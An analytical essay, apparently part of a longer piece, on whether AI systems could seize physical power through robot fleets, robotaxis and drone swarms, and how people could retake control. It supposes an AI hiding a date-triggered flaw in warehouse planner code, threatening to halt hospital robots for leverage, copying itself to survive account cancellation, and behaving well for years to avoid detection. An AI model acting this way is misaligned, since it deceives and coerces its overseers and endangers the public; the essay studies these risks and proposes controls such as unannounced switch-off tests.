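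The robots' own AI models may also be vulnerable to manipulation. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used messages to make robots controlled by language models, including a Unitree robot dog, behave harmfully. An intruder who could send such a robot ordinary messages might not need an administrator's account.

### AI agents that companies have put in charge

When an AI system is lawfully appointed to manage a fleet, the owner gives it an account and everyone expects it to issue commands, so it doesn't need to break into the platform.

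Amazon's Eluna is the clearest deployed example in a warehouse. When Amazon announced a pilot, it described a system that would recommend actions to operators. *Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that also takes some actions itself. In one application, the system investigates signs of trouble in a warehouse's robotic conveyors. At one site, it has investigated about 8,000 of these signs, raising 3,435 alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets.

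In another application, Eluna processes requests about expired, damaged or recalled goods. It reads each request, checks the inventory records and can order the item to be picked for a worker to inspect. In an evaluation on real requests, 84.1 per cent ended with an order to pick, 13.7 per cent with a rejection, and only 2.2 per cent with a referral to a person. Experts who reviewed a sample estimated that Eluna had handled 94.4 per cent correctly. An incorrect pick wastes a worker's time and can block the queue.

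This is real but limited authority over physical work. Liu and colleagues do not say whether robots fetch the items, and they describe no tool for steering a robot or replacing its software. Eluna follows Amazon's written procedures, which the designers turned into a map of permitted steps, and it receives only the tools for its current job. The tools probably limit Eluna more firmly than the map, which guides its reasoning but does not make deviation impossible.

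Amazon could widen this authority without building a new agent, because each new job needs only a new package of instructions and tools. A separate AI system drafts the procedures from company documents and interviews with experts, who correct them until the results agree well enough with their own judgement. The people who approve each package therefore decide how much Eluna can do, and a series of sensible small additions could eventually amount to control of a site.

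An AI may gain more influence by configuring a fleet than by dispatching it. In *Late Autumn* (2026), AI agents rewrote the software that assigns tasks and plans routes for a simulated warehouse modelled on a real one. The researchers scored the results on random conditions hidden from the agents, because an agent could otherwise appear to improve the planner by luck. In a warehouse that installed such a planner, the AI's work would affect every robot's route, even if the AI never had an account there. The scores measured how much work the warehouse completed, so a bad planner would score poorly, but one written to misbehave on a particular date could easily go undetected.

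*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) tested what happens when language models give orders to teams of robots. Even with a register of what each robot could do, 23 to 29 per cent of the orders were unsafe. A fixed program that checked every order before it went out eliminated the unsafe ones. In a live simulation with eight deliberately introduced faults, none got through when the check was in place, but without it all eight did, and six made a robot move. The researchers conclude that language models can help with planning but should not have the authority to execute plans.

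The result supports the sceptics because a simple check can stop an AI's bad orders, at least the kinds the check's designers anticipated. It also supports those who worry, because the unsafe orders came from ordinary mistakes, so an AI could cause harm without hostile aims. A company in a hurry could also leave out the check.

### One person, one sentence and a group of drones

The American military wants to put AI between a commander and a group of machines. In a $100 million contest, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and a partner office asked for software, called an orchestrator, that turns plain language into orders for a mixed fleet of autonomous vehicles. According to Breaking Defense, one service member without special training should be able to command the whole fleet. A general quoted in DIU's announcement called the human "the ethical decision maker".

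One of the sample commands tells the vehicles to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A person decides what the vehicles should do, but software may have to decide whether an approaching boat is a threat. DroneDJ (2026) reported that people familiar with the contest wanted to limit generative AI to translating commands. That limit would help, but a mistranslated order could still misdirect every vehicle in the group.

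Anthropic and Google, which build some of the most capable AI models, both applied to a Pentagon drone swarm contest. Anthropic submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Google was among the successful applicants but withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The contest is evidence of what the Pentagon wants to buy, but it doesn't show what any AI system now commands.

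### What the commands could achieve

Vermeer and colleagues imagine an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which robots, vehicles and drones deliver explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks. In their scenario, driverless locomotives block the railways and driverless vehicles keep emergency services off the highways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping.

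In this attack, blocking roads would be much easier than delivering explosives. Driverless cars have already blocked roads by accident, and someone with a fleet-wide stop command could probably do it on purpose. A robotaxi platform can also send a car to a refinery, but somebody has to obtain the explosives and put them in the boot. An AI might pay people to help or deceive them into helping, as Carlsmith suggests, but it would then depend on those people as well as on the fleet.

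Most robots are even less useful for purposes they weren't built for. A warehouse robot can carry shelves around one building, and a mower can cut grass. Vermeer and colleagues agree that a hacked Roomba vacuum could do far less harm than a hacked humanoid, and they recommend building robots with only the abilities their work requires.

Sceptics can overstate this point, because a familiar command can be dangerous in the wrong circumstances. A woman died at an Alabama factory when an industrial robot restarted (IOActive, 2026). At some VDA 5050 sites, fleet control can resume a robot that a worker has paused by hand. That command could injure someone clearing a jam unless a separately wired safety system prevented it. Normal dispatch commands would also be enough to send 500 robotaxis to the same junction.

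A human operator can drive only one car remotely at a time, but an AI system could drive 3,000 by running a copy of itself for each. The platform would have to permit remote driving, and each copy would need a fast connection and enough computing power. It would be hard to hide 3,000 unexplained video streams from whoever pays for them.

An AI could benefit from being able to disrupt the machines even if it could not make them do anything new. It could threaten to stop a hospital's delivery robots unless staff gave it access to something else. Janosik thinks the risk is greatest where robots do work that cannot easily stop. But a threat reveals that someone has control, and the hospital may disconnect the server in response. The AI has leverage only while losing the robots would be worse for the hospital than giving in.

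### Limits that an update can and cannot remove

An update can remove a speed limit set in software, but it cannot strengthen a motor that is too weak to crush a hand. Vermeer and colleagues therefore include limits on speed, reach and force among their possible rules. They also suggest that robots should accept updates only while stationary and connected by cable to an authorised charging station.

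The cable rule would stop an intruder from rewriting a robot's software by radio during a job. It would do little against a harmful update signed by the maker, because the station would pass it on like any other. If every robot charged once a day, the whole fleet could have the update by the next day. The proposals also contain a conflict. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning most wireless reception but keeping an encrypted channel through which authorised people can direct a robot away from danger, and that channel would be a control point.

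General-purpose robots would weaken the sceptics' case most. Dent (2026) reports in *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* that people can now control Proteus, which moves carts, in plain language. This makes the robot easier to instruct, but it still has no hands. A humanoid with the same interface could unload a lorry, open a door or unplug another machine, so whoever controlled a stolen account could do much more with it. Until such robots are common, the argument that fleet platforms would give an AI system physical power applies much better to the fleets companies hope to build than to the ones they have.

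### How quickly people could take control back

Staff can stop the robots by switching off their chargers at the fuse box. If warehouse robots run for four hours on a charge and their batteries are at evenly spread levels, half will stop within two hours and all of them within four. This would work even if the fleet platform also managed the chargers, as Agility's does, because the fuse box works without the platform.

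Cars spread across a city are harder to recover. If 1,000 cars stop responding to central commands and 50 tow trucks can each remove two an hour, clearing the streets takes ten hours. A patient waiting for an ambulance cannot wait that long, but ten hours is a very short time for an AI that wants lasting power. Robots need charging, tyres and spare parts, mostly from people who could refuse to provide them. An attack that needs only a few minutes of control is therefore much more plausible than one that needs a month. The difference would shrink if robots could charge and repair one another. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots have taken over people's work, there may be too few trained people left to restore services.

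The response to an attack would also go beyond the affected fleet. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, and cites the retreat from nuclear power after several accidents as a precedent. China froze new robotaxi permits nationwide after a single fault stopped robotaxis in Wuhan, even though nobody was injured. Regulators would probably react at least as strongly to an AI takeover.

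All of this assumes that people would notice an AI misbehaving, but Carlsmith argues that a capable AI with long-term aims might behave well for years because an early attempt to take power would risk detection. Early failures in weaker systems could alert people, but more capable systems would be better at predicting which attempts would get caught. An AI lawfully appointed to run a fleet has the least need to hurry, because if it does the job well, the owner will give it more machines and withdrawing its authority will become steadily harder.

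Sceptics can fairly object that a theory is very hard to test if it treats good behaviour as consistent with hidden hostility. But they can still favour a practical test of control, which doesn't require settling what the AI wants. An operator could switch the AI off without warning for a day every few months and run the fleet without it. An operator that can't do this has lost the ability to take control back.

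### Governments, company insiders and foreign manufacturers

People can also hold this kind of power, and in some respects the argument applies to them more easily.

| Holder | How it gets a control point | What could restrain it | How others could take control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Orders the operator to act | Courts, elections, a company's refusal | Very hard if the government controls the courts and police |
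| Company insider | Has an account, or appoints people who do | Colleagues, logs, a second approval | Dismiss the person and cancel the keys |
| Foreign manufacturer | Signs the machines' software | Lost sales, retaliation | Block updates, then find another source of software |
| AI system | Breaks in, persuades or receives an appointment | Limited permissions, checks it cannot change | Cancel its access and find any copies |

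A government can take control of a fleet most easily, because it can give the company orders instead of having to find a flaw in its servers. California's order keeping Waymo off the freeways shows how well this works for a legitimate purpose. The same power would be most dangerous if a government no longer obeyed its own courts, because nobody with the authority to reverse an order would be willing to reverse it.

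The risk of an insider controlling a robot fleet came up publicly in October 2025, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, discussed the company's Optimus humanoid robots with investors. Musk worried about building an "enormous robot army" and then being ousted, and wanted "a strong influence" over it but not control, Electrek (2025) reported. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025), he wanted enough votes for that influence, "but not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane". Shareholders' votes affect control of the robots indirectly. They help decide who runs the company, and that person can influence who holds the signing keys. The ability to fire Musk is a safeguard only if Tesla's engineers obey the board instead of the chief executive it has just dismissed.

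Vermeer and colleagues fear that Chinese makers could gain a hidden ability to spy and commit sabotage if they came to dominate the American robot market. A foreign manufacturer doesn't need to hack into its robots, because customers already install the software it signs. But an attack would probably destroy its export business, so it makes most sense in a war or under pressure from the manufacturer's own government. Spying is more tempting because it can continue unnoticed.

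An AI system differs from these holders in motive as well as means. Some people certainly want power over others, but the case that an AI would want it rests largely on the idea that power helps with many different goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes this reasoning and notes that it can be disputed in many ways. Even if the reasoning is right about power in general, control of a few hundred cleaning robots would help with very few goals.

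Punishment might also fail to deter an AI, whereas an insider may fear prison and a manufacturer may fear losing its customers. If the AI had copied itself elsewhere, cancelling one account would not remove it. However, an AI without machines has to find people willing to do its physical work, while a government can send soldiers if its robots fail.

A person's attempt to seize control of a fleet could also make it easier for an AI system to take control of it. A ruler or chief executive could use AI agents to replace employees who would refuse their orders, but this would also remove the people who could notice that the agents had stopped obeying. The risk would increase the more the ruler or executive relied on AI.
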